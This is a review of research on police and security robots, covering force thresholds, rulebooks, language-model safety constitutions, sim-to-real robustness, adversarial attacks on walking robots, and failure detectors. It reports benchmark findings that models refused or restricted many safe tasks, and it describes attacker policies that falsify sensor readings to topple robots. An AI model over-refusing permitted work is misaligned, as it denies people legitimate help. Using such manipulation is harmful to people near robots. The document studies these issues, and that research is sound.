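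Copying an officer's rules into a robot would also set the wrong thresholds for using force. The law gives police latitude partly because they face danger, and Isaacs and colleagues argue that this reason is much weaker for a robot whose operator is somewhere safe. They think shooting at a robot hardly justifies force in return. The threshold also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If wrongful force does 10 units of harm and failing to stop an attack on an officer does 90, force is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 10%. If the attack threatens only a robot, and failing to stop it does 1 unit of harm, the threshold rises to 91%. Isaacs and colleagues also see a strong case for never arming police robots.

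However, a readable rule does not guarantee that an injured person will receive compensation. In the United States, qualified immunity protects officers from paying damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right, and courts often require a precedent with nearly identical facts. In one case, an earlier ruling against releasing a police dog on someone lying down did not help a man who was sitting with his arms raised when police released a dog on him. Isaacs and colleagues expect robots to keep creating situations that no court has considered, so people injured by a robot in a new kind of situation may be the least likely to win.

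### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, kept rules but made them less rigid. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, starting at zero for full compliance, instead of only a yes or no. The speed-limit rule might measure how long the car spent above 45 km/h. A rule about harm measures the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies, so braking still lowers the score when the car cannot avoid the crash.

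A rulebook ranks these rules by priority, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less. Even if every outcome is bad, the car still picks the least bad one, which is an advantage in situations nobody planned for.

The ranking can change what a car does in an emergency. Censi and colleagues gave their planning software a scene in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's fault above those caused by others, the car stayed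 in its lane and crashed at a higher speed into the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

Strict ranking can also make a robot's response disproportionate, because the smallest gain under a higher rule outweighs any loss under a lower one. A patrol robot whose top rule is to minimize the risk of touching anybody could block an ambulance for a minute to cut that risk from 0.002% to 0.001%. Designers can avoid this by giving the two rules equal rank and adding their weighted scores, but then somebody has to choose the weights, which raises the same disagreements as the costs in the earlier patrol example.

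nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. They regarded only human safety, at the top, as settled. With twelve groups, that leaves 55 pairs whose order is open to debate. They wanted the public and regulators to decide the important ones, since engineers should not.

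Adding a rule to a rulebook after a surprise is also risky. The new rule is guaranteed to preserve the existing preferences only if it has the lowest priority. A rule against obstructing paramedics should rank near the top, where it could reverse decisions that engineers have already tested. The software also has to recognize the paramedics and predict the result of each possible movement, so recognition errors can make it apply the rules wrongly.

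### Limits based on self-defence law

Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, looked for limits on how robots move near people by asking when a frightened person may lawfully attack one. Under American law, this generally depends on whether the person reasonably, even if mistakenly, believed that physical harm was imminent and whether the response was proportionate to the threat. Since a robot is property with no right of self-preservation, even a fairly small threat can justify destroying it. A robot can therefore keep a safe distance from everyone and still give a passer-by legal grounds to destroy it.

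In one hypothetical case, a robot follows a tired person home at night, quietly and at a constant distance, then speeds up to overtake. The same behaviour might not bother anyone at noon. If the robot's rule takes only "pedestrian ahead" and a distance as inputs, it cannot distinguish the two situations.

In another case, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner, cannot keep its programmed distance, and switches to a fallback "safe mode" in which it sits down. Its designers presumably thought sitting looked harmless, but the startled passer-by sees a machine make another sudden movement that he cannot interpret. A robot using a rulebook could do better, because it could still compare sitting down with standing still or backing away after the distance rule had failed. But somebody would first have to write a rule about startling people.

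It is difficult to turn this legal idea into limits for a robot. Zhu and colleagues make recommendations, such as new industry standards for how robots should treat strangers, but propose no minimum distance or maximum speed. They note that self-defence law varies between states and attitudes to robots vary between people. Copying human manners may not work either. They cite an experiment in which people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly but a human more when he approached slowly. Making a robot easy to see can also cause problems. In one of their examples, a robot stays in the centre of a person's view and prevents him from reading bus numbers. They analyse robots as perceived threats and leave for later the question of when a robot may protect somebody, so their analysis cannot determine when a security robot may stand in someone's way.

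### Written principles for language models

Software might be able to work from the word "reasonable" itself if nobody can convert it into metres and seconds. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They gave a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, a "constitution" of plain-language rules and had it judge whether an instruction to a robot violated them. Because the model receives the scene and its context, it can allow a demolition robot to pick up a chainsaw but forbid a robot butler to do so while clearing the table.

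Much of the rule-writing was automatic. A vision-language model listed hazards to add to ordinary photographs, and an image generator added them. The vision-language model then wrote good and bad instructions for each new scene, and rules against the bad ones. Another procedure searched for a situation in which a rule gave the wrong result, amended the rule and repeated the search. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being would forbid life-saving surgery, so the amended version required the robot to minimize harm.

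With the best overall constitution, which had 128 rules and nearly 300,000 characters, the model agreed with human judgments 84.3% of the time, against 58.6% without a constitution. These figures exaggerate the benefit in normal use because each averages a normal condition with one in which the researchers told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed. In the normal condition the scores were 87.7% and 83.6%, and the model without a constitution had to answer a more ambiguous question. A two-line constitution about what a good person would do scored 88.8% in the normal condition after one amendment, slightly more than the long one. In the reversed condition, the long constitution scored 80.9% and the short one 61.3%. Detailed rules helped mainly when the model's own judgment was unreliable, which could matter if somebody tampered with a police robot.

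Rules become somewhat less predictable when a model interprets them. In one live demonstration, the model correctly allowed a person to cut a banana with a knife. In another, it rejected this because it classified the banana as fragile, and a rule protected fragile items. The model does cite the rule it applies, which gives people something to challenge. Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution can be perfect, that its rules may conflict, and that interpreting them requires common sense.

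These scores come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, and researchers have since made the tests more demanding. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces 164 pairs, each with an image and a written constraint, to measure how often models violate instructions meant for a particular robot. But obeying a constraint is still a narrower task than choosing a proportionate response.

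Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, come closer to testing that choice. They showed 16 models computer-generated scenes from homes, workplaces and public places, with an instruction for a robot. The model could carry on, carry on with safeguards, refuse or ask a question. In image-sequence tasks, it could also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a human. A fully correct answer had to choose the right kind of response, identify the risk and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 16, gave fully correct answers in 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences. No robot moved in these tests, and the models were not working from a constitution, so the scores measure general judgment more than the value of written principles.

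The leading commercial models erred mostly towards caution, restricting between 26.3% and 75.4% of safe tasks. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 restricted 49.2% of the safe tasks but wrongly carried on in only 4.6% of those that needed an intervention. This balance would be sensible if missing a danger were much worse than interrupting a safe task. On patrol, however, harmless situations vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so a robot with the same tendency would interrupt many people unnecessarily.

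Recognizing a danger did not always lead to a good response. When a sequence called for safeguards and GPT-6 Astra both chose the right kind of response and identified the risk, it still proposed inadequate handling 27.1% of the time. Some models built specifically for robots chose the right kind of response less often than a fixed rule would have. Always answering "carry on with safeguards" would have been the right kind of response in 30.0% of the sequences, while RoboBrain2.0-7B chose correctly in 14.6%.

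Cui and colleagues also trained a small model on safety examples, and its score on single images rose from 37.3% to 52.2%. In the sequences, it no longer tried to handle failures that needed a human. But it often applied the same caution where it wasn't needed, handing over 55.6% of the failures it could have fixed itself, up from 7.1%, and restricting 71.9% of the harmless tasks.

Developers can combine a model's judgment with fixed rules. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes a design in which a model reasons about whether an action is safe and simpler systems, such as collision avoidance, operate beneath it. The fixed rules handle situations where one response is nearly always suitable, such as stopping before an impact. But collision avoidance cannot correct a bad judgment that involves no collision, such as ordering a collapsed man to leave.

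## What experiments find when simulation-trained robots meet new conditions

The proofs for domain randomization apply to a robot only while the real world resembles one of its simulations. To test robots outside that range, researchers train a robot, deliberately change something and count the failures. In the experiments so far, robots often coped with moderate changes to familiar conditions, and a few did better in reality than in simulation. Performance declined gradually under some changes but collapsed under others, such as a softer floor or a moved camera.

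### A humanoid on a gym mat

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, tested walking policies for TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, roughly 100-kilogram humanoid. They trained some policies with ordinary domain randomization, varying settings such as ground friction and the mass of each body part by up to 40%. They trained others with a new method that disturbs the torques (turning forces) at the robot's joints. A small neural network with random weights computes each disturbance from the robot's current state, and the simulator draws a new network for every run. The disturbance can therefore depend on how far a knee is bent or how fast it moves, an effect that a fixed friction setting cannot reproduce.

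In one test, the robot had to walk at 0.4 metres a second for 20 seconds, in 2,048 runs for each method. The policy trained with ordinary randomization succeeded in 94.1% of runs within the range of conditions it was trained on. When the researchers widened most of the ranges by 10%, and the friction range by more, its success rate fell to 89.5%. Its failures rose by 80%, from 120 to 216. The new method's success rate fell from 99.7% to 98.4%. All the runs were simulated, so these figures do not measure the gap between simulated and real-world performance.

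Changes that the training settings could not represent hurt performance far more. Cha and colleagues added springs to the simulated joints and commanded the robot to walk at 0.8 metres a second. Of three policies trained with ordinary randomization, each from a different random start, two collapsed and the third made no headway. The new method's policies averaged 0.36 metres a second. When the simulated ground was soft and rough and the robot's feet were altered, all three ordinary policies fell within six seconds. The new method's three policies kept walking for the full minute, but at little more than half the commanded speed.

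The team then moved the policies to the real TOCABI without further training. On an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, policies from all the methods followed speed commands about equally well, so ordinary simulation training was good enough there. For a harder trial, the researchers fitted different feet that added 3 kilograms each, mounted extra batteries and sent the robot across a gym mat 6 centimetres thick. All three ordinary policies fell, while all three from the new method stayed up. The hardware trials confirmed that the new method was sturdier, but three policies per method on a two-metre mat are too few to estimate a failure rate. The team that designed the new method also chose the mat and the extra weight, and an independent tester might have chosen changes that suited the method less.

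Randomizing more widely would not necessarily have helped the ordinary policies. When Cha and colleagues compared three ranges of randomization, training with the middle range gave the smallest typical error in following forward-speed commands under normal conditions. The error was 0.20 metres a second, compared with 0.27 for the widest range and 0.35 for the narrowest.

### Measuring the gap on Spot

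Engineers can also make the simulator more like the robot. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this without taking the robot apart. They trained an initial policy with default simulator settings. They then had a real Spot follow four sequences of commands, five times each, and recorded its joint positions, joint speeds and the policy's actions. Afterward, simulated Spots followed the same commands.

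Miller and colleagues compared the overall distributions of the simulated and real data instead of comparing the two recordings moment by moment, because a tiny early difference grows until the robots are in quite different positions. One of their two measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a heap of earth. A search program then adjusted eight settings that the team could not easily measure, covering friction in the joints and the torque the motors can produce at different speeds. It tried ten groups of settings in each of 100 rounds to find the group that made the simulated data most like the real data.

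After the team retrained the policy with the fitted settings, Spot ran at a sustained 5.2 metres a second on a rubber running track. The earlier policy had reached 3.7 or 3.8 (the paper gives both figures), and Spot's default controller reaches 1.6. The robot could also run with all four feet off the ground at once, which it had failed to do on the hardware before.

However, a running track is an easy surface, and the speed record shows how well the simulator matched the robot's motors, not how the robot copes with surprises. The team also tested Spot on plexiglass covered with soapy water. It recovered from slips there, even after a knee hit the ground, but the paper does not give the number of attempts. The simulator left out limits on the robot's power supply, so the real legs swung forward more slowly than the simulated ones. The policy was a research controller, and nothing suggests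 that any police force uses it.

### Small disturbances at the worst moment

Random tests can make a walking robot look much safer than it is. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied four standard push tests to a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with forces of up to 100 newtons (about the weight of a 10-kilogram load) in each direction. The robot did not fall once in 1,000 trials. They then trained an attacker policy that was rewarded for making the robot fall. Under the same force limits, the attacker made it fall every time.

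The attacker received the same readings as the walking policy, so it could learn to time its pushes for when the robot was least able to recover. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and only three succeeded. The fastest of the three took 4 seconds on average. An attacker that, like the volunteers, could not see the joint readings took 1.4 seconds.

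Because that walking policy was simple, the researchers next tested a much stronger one, which the winning team had used in the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. This time the attacker falsified the robot's estimate of its own orientation and altered its speed commands. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance on flat ground in both simulation and reality, though the team stopped the real robot before it hit the floor. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed up in both, so testing only up to 2 degrees would have missed the failure.

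Errors of 3 degrees are realistic. The robot's estimate was off by almost that much during an ordinary indoor walk, and such errors grow on slippery or uneven ground. But ordinary errors are unlikely to follow the attacker's sequence, so the experiment shows that a dangerous sequence exists, not how often a patrol robot would meet one.

In simulation, false orientation readings, bad commands or small forces on the feet did not topple the stronger policy on their own, but any two of them together did. A test programme that varies one condition at a time would have missed these failures.

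Shi and colleagues fixed the weakness by retraining the policy with the attacker present in 5% of cases. Newly trained attackers could no longer topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The retrained robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original had quickly lost it, and it followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

Later work suggests that such repairs are hard to generalize. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods for training robust policies under 273 settings of disturbance, including sensor errors, delays and altered physics. The robust methods beat standard training on average, but both got markedly worse as the disturbances grew. Methods did not reliably do better against the kinds of disturbance they were designed for. A police force therefore can't assume that a robot advertised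 as robust to sensor noise will withstand sensor noise better than its competitors.

### Why a cruder simulator worked better for navigation

Miller and colleagues improved Spot's running by making the simulated motors more realistic, but less realism can be better for teaching a robot to find its way through a building. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building with a depth camera and no map. One version of the simulator calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The simplified version ignored leg movement and, once a second, moved the whole robot to wherever the policy's speed command would take it, unless something was in the way.

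The researchers then tested the policies on a real Spot robot in an office lobby with sofas, tables and bookshelves. For each type of training, they ran three separately trained policies on five routes averaging 10 metres, for a total of 15 runs. Policies from the simplified simulator reached the goal every time. Those from two simulators with detailed physics succeeded in 40% and 67% of runs. The policies with the 40% success rate also came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle about 41 times per run, compared with 3 times for policies trained in the simplified version of the same simulator.

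The simplified simulator's speed explains part of the difference. In a comparison on another four-legged robot, the policy trained in it got about 500 million steps of practice in three days, while the one trained in the detailed simulator got 50 million in seven. The extra practice improved route-finding, and the policy from the simplified simulator still did better by 12 percentage points when both had to control simulated legs in detail.

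Errors in the detailed physics also affected what the policies learned. The simulated legs could become unstable at high speed, unlike the real ones, and the policies trained on them tended to command low speeds and get stuck near obstacles. These policies did badly even when the researchers moved them from one detailed simulator to another. Training a policy without simulated legs prevented it from learning behaviour based on their errors.

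Truong and colleagues did find one kind of realism useful. They recorded 6,000 differences between the speeds they commanded and the speeds the real Spot robot reached. They then added similar errors to the simplified simulator. The success rate stayed at 100%, and the robot took more direct routes.

The method needs a robot that already walks well, because the simplified simulator leaves walking to the manufacturer's controller. It could not have trained Spot to run or TOCABI to cross a mat. The perfect score could also be partly luck, since a robot that succeeds 82% of the time would complete all 15 runs in about one of every 20 such tests. The obstacles were furniture, so a security firm can't tell from the result how the robot would move through a crowd.

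*Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) describes a harder task for Spot in a less controlled building. The robot searched a university floor for 11 kinds of object, from fridges to whiteboard markers. Its software combined existing recognition models with estimates of which objects belong in which rooms. The developers had tested the software in a simulator but had not trained it there. The real robot found the right object in 30 of 66 trials (45.5%), compared with 53.9% in simulation.

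That difference of 8.4 points is weak evidence of a performance gap. With only 66 trials, chance could move the result by about 12 points in either direction, and the real test included small objects that the simulated one did not. The individual failures are more informative. Fifteen trials ended at the wrong object and 14 ran out of time. In five, the robot entered an off-limits area, and in two, the operator stopped it as it tried to walk through a glass wall that its sensors had not detected. All seven of the off-limits and glass-wall failures occurred in trials from one of the two starting points. Tests from the other starting point alone would have shown a 58% success rate and none of these seven failures.

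### Models that turn pictures and instructions into actions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, so one network handles both recognition and action. None of the police robots described earlier is publicly known to use one, but researchers have tested these models under changed conditions more systematically than most other robot software. Many of the tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. The best models succeed in more than 95% of these tasks, but the standard test repeats the training tasks with only tiny changes in where the objects start, so a model can score well by memorizing movements.

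Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one condition at a time for ten models. The results for four of them show how uneven the damage was (success rates in per cent):

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 50.3 |
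| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 34.3 |
| Wording | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

The model π0-fast scored lowest under normal conditions but did best when the camera moved, so a buyer who compared only the normal scores would have ranked it last. Moving the camera is a mild change for a robot on a street, where a collision or repair could easily shift the camera by a few centimetres.

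Some models handled new conditions much better with a second camera on the robot arm's wrist. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of tasks after the main camera moved, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. Wrist cameras also helped when the lighting changed, since the close-up view of the object changes less than the view of the whole scene. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks.

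Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm on average, partly because the instructions had little effect on what the models did. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction at all. When the instruction named the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, models tended to carry on with the original task, and success fell almost to zero. A robot like this would appear to handle unusual wording well but would tend to continue its old task when given a new order.

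*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in other forms. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the simulated arm reached for the empty spot where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was a string of random letters. A model that could put a bowl on a stove and turn on a stove failed when given both tasks in a single instruction.

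Zhou and colleagues also measured how far an object could move before a model failed. Success for OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. The failure is sudden, probably because the models repeat a memorized movement that still reaches an object near its usual place but misses one farther away. Averaging over small and large displacements would make the decline look gradual. Their headline claim that performance collapses to 0.0% is too sweeping, though, because π0.5 kept a 38% success rate on one group of tasks when objects moved.

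Newer models perform much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across the changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, against 98.2% under normal conditions, so its model still fails almost seven times as often when conditions change. When the starting pose changed, it succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% to 50.3% for the models in the table. These figures come from the model's developers, who acknowledge that moved cameras and large rearrangements remain difficult. Developers now also compare models by how much performance each loses under changed conditions. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures every model against its own normal score, so that general capability is not mistaken for robustness.

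All the LIBERO tests run in a simulator, so they can isolate the effect of a moved camera precisely, which is difficult on a real robot. But they leave out loose joints, delays and anything else the simulator omits. The researchers also choose every change in advance, so developers can train for those changes. Scores may rise partly because of this training, which would make the model seem better than it is at handling changes that nobody put in the test.

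### Recognizing people and judging confidence

A patrol robot most needs to recognize people. In *PeopleSansPeople*, Erfanian Ebadi, Jhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to locate parts of the human body, first on synthetic images and then on real photographs. The synthetic images helped greatly when real photographs were scarce but only slightly when they were plentiful. They are therefore most useful for rarely photographed situations, such as someone collapsed behind a car, provided that developers think to include them.

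*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested how well networks' calibration holds up when pictures are degraded with increasingly strong blur, noise and similar effects. The networks made more mistakes, and their calibration also got worse. A common correction, which rescales confidence scores to fit a sample of ordinary pictures, worked well on such pictures but poorly on badly degraded ones. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks generally held up best, though its calibration also got worse under strong changes.

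In simulation, Chua and colleagues' software accepted an object only if the software's confidence was above 50%. On the real Spot robot, motion blur and camera distortion made it miss things as large as wheelie bins, so the team lowered the thresholds for its two recognition stages to 30% and 35%. This let the robot find more objects, but it may also have contributed to the 15 trials that ended at the wrong object. If a security robot used such a threshold to decide when to challenge a person, a setting that worked while the robot stood still could be wrong while it moved.

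None of these teams set out to test a robot with a frightened, hostile or injured person. The closest they came to hostility was when an operator disturbed the retrained ANYmal during its trials, and the robot stayed on its feet. Such a test would also need different measures of success, since Truong and colleagues counted a run as a success if Spot reached its destination, whatever it passed on the way.

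## Whether robots can notice that they are out of their depth and ask for help

A robot that follows a fixed rule responds to whatever category its software assigns to a situation. Designers can instead have the software estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and have the robot act, stop or ask a person based on that estimate. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on video games and robot arms. The methods work fairly well on problems that resemble past ones, but their guarantees do not cover events that nobody anticipated.

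### Finding the blind spots a simulator leaves

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car trained in a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. The car keeps driving when an ambulance approaches because its software cannot tell a road with an ambulance from one without. More practice in the same simulator cannot correct this. The paper calls a simulated situation a blind spot if the learned action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to the software.

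Under this definition, one bad outcome proves that a blind spot exists, but many good ones do not rule it out. If an ambulance appears in one of every 500 street scenes, a supervisor who checks 100 random scenes has an 82% chance of never seeing one.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues had a teacher either demonstrate a task or watch the learner and correct it. A program used this feedback to estimate which situations were probably blind spots, and the learner asked for help in those. The tests used two simple video games, and the teacher was another program that had information the learner lacked. In a game based on Flappy Bird, flying high near a copper pipe brought a heavy penalty, but the learner could not detect what the pipes were made of. The learner averaged −316 points if it never asked for help and 13 if it always asked. After training with a teacher that corrected only serious mistakes,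 it asked 14% of the time and averaged −125, which closed 58% of the gap between those two scores.

Demonstrations could be worse than useless. The teacher flew low near copper pipes from the start, so the learner got no feedback about flying high there. In one version, the teacher also reviewed the points where the learner would have acted differently and marked the harmless ones. The learner in that version asked for help only 5% of the time and had an average score of −373. Similarly, a guard who always steers a patrol robot clear of fire exits never shows it what to do once it has blocked one.

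Ramakrishnan's group later had the software look for unfamiliar features whenever a human demonstrator did something unexpected. Temming's *A new AI training program helps robots own their ignorance* gives the example of a person who hesitates at a crosswalk despite having the right of way. The software then picks up a siren, which its simulator never included, and from then on defers to human judgment whenever it detects one. At the time, the group had tested this only in virtual worlds. The approach needs a demonstrator who encounters the strange event during training and a robot whose sensors can detect it.

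### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction does not require anyone to find the blind spots first. It converts a model's confidence scores into a set of plausible actions and guarantees how often that set will include the right one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect N cases that the model did not train on and have people mark the right action in each. Give each case a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action.
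2. Choose an acceptable error rate, ε. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
3. In a new case, keep every action in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q.
4. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th-lowest score. Suppose q is 0.70, so the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 30%. It finds a man lying in a closed loading yard, and its model gives 50% to asking whether he needs help, 35% to telling him to leave and 15% to driving on. Two actions remain, so the robot asks an operator to choose. If the first figure had been 80%, only that action would have remained, and the robot would have taken it without consulting an operator.

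The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and when it is, the set includes the right action. Poor confidence scores from the model don't invalidate the guarantee, but they usually leave more actions in the set, so the robot asks more questions.

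### The KnowNo experiments

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the method to robots that plan with a large language model. In their system, KnowNo, the model generates four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". They calibrated the system on 400 example scenarios.

Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort toy food according to a person's tastes, but gave its model information about only some of those tastes. The robot completed 74% of its 50 trials, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it could not ask for help. However, it asked for help in 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a patrol robot might ask much less often.

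In an office kitchen, a mobile robot was given instructions such as to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was one metal bowl and one plastic one. The target was for it to choose a correct plan 85% of the time. It did so 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers choosing a plan, not physically carrying it out. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, a model less suited to the multiple-choice questions used, the robot still chose a correct plan 87% of the time but asked for help 86% of the time, up from 67%.

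The guarantee also depends on the text given to the model describing the scene correctly. If a patrol robot's camera software labelled a collapsed man as a bag, the model would probably propose only actions suited to a bag.

### Detecting a failure while it happens

KnowNo has the robot ask for help before it acts, while a run-time failure detector monitors the robot as it works and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Designers can set the threshold with the same ranking argument. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs for each task and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. Another successful run of the same kind then has at most a 1-in-20 chance of causing a false alarm.

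In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a failure detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs, because nobody can collect examples of every way to fail. They compared several scores, most of which measure how unusual the robot's observations or planned movements are. Balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robot arms that folded towels and cleaned up spills. This measure averages the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not, so guessing gives 50%. These figures appear to use the best score for each task, so using one score for every task would give somewhat lower accuracy.

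*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that reads the internal activity of a vision-language-action model and learns from both successes and failures. It is mainly judged by how often it scores a random failed run higher than a random successful one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. In simulation, the detector did this 81% of the time for tasks from its training and 78% for new ones.

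*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) gave the detector a harder test. It was trained on three tasks and tested on seven new ones, whereas in the original simulation it was trained on seven and tested on three. The table shows the same measure for new tasks, in per cent, with three different models controlling the robot.

| Robot model | SAFE, original test | SAFE, harder test | FailureSpot, harder test |
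|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 73.3 | 67.7 | 81.8 |
| π0-FAST | 80.4 | 69.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenVLA | 73.5 | 54.5 | 50.3 |

SAFE's training treats a failed run as a failure from the first second, even if the robot did well until it dropped a pot. For FailureSpot, people took a small share of the runs and marked the moment when things went wrong. These labels helped with two of the robot models, but with OpenVLA neither detector did much better than guessing. Patrol work is closer to the harder test, because a patrol robot will meet many more kinds of event than its developers can include in training.

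Ma and colleagues also report that, at its most accurate setting, FailureSpot raised alarms before the average time at which people saw failures begin. However, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can get a low detection time by raising an alarm at the start of every run.

The best recent results come from *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026). With one robot model in simulation, the detector caught 99% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 3%, typically 10 time steps after the failure began. On a real arm putting a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm. Two seconds is long enough for a slow robot to brake, but a remote operator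 would struggle to understand a strange scene in that time.

In a second task, stacking cups, the detector caught every failure with the second cup but none with the first, because attempts that failed on the first cup ended before reaching any state the detector had learned. Ahmed and colleagues also generate a short written explanation of each failure, which could save an operator time, but the explanations were right about the problem in only 3 of the 8 stove failures they could check.

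As with the trespasser alarm, most alerts would be false if failures were rare. If a robot attempted 1,000 tasks and failed at 10, a detector that performed as well as it did in simulation would catch nearly all 10 failures and raise about 30 false alarms.

### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees for these detectors limit false alarms but not missed failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), for example, guarantees only that new successful runs will trigger alarms no more often than the user specifies. A detector that never raised an alarm would meet that guarantee. KnowNo's guarantee covers wrong choices, but only on average, so it could hold even if the robot mishandled every unfamiliar event, as long as such events were rare.

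Both guarantees also require new cases to resemble the held-out ones, a condition that is not fully met even in ordinary use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) acknowledges that the guarantees do not strictly hold after deployment, because successive readings are related, parts wear out and sensors drift.

An unanticipated event breaks the assumption more severely, and Xu and colleagues tested a mild version. They set the thresholds on ordinary runs, then gave the real robots a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, or a green towel when training had included only white and grey ones. Most of the scores became less accurate, and some raised alarms on almost every run, including successful ones. In simulation, where the surprise was a camera raised by 10 centimetres, the old thresholds still worked well.

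Asking for help too often in a strange scene may be tolerable, since it mainly takes up the operator's time, but failing to ask is more dangerous. If the software mistakes a man having a seizure for a man asleep, the model might assign 80% to telling him to leave. Only that action would pass the 30% cutoff from the earlier example, so the robot would order him to leave without asking anyone.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to base new thresholds for each setting on successful runs there, which improved the results on the real robots. But someone has to foresee the setting and collect those runs first.

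A reweighted version of conformal prediction counts some held-out cases more than others. If 10% of the held-out cases happened at night but the robot does half its patrols at night, each night case gets a weight of 5 and each day case about 0.56. This corrects for a known change in the mix of cases, but it cannot help with an event unlike any of the held-out cases, because there is no similar case to give more weight.

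An adaptive version changes the threshold as the robot works, so that the robot asks for help more often after a mistake and less often after a run of successes. This can keep the long-run error rate near the target even when conditions change. However, someone has to tell the software when it was wrong, and a robot that sends a sick man away may never get that feedback. The threshold also adjusts only after the first mistakes, which may already have hurt someone.

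### Choosing a fallback action

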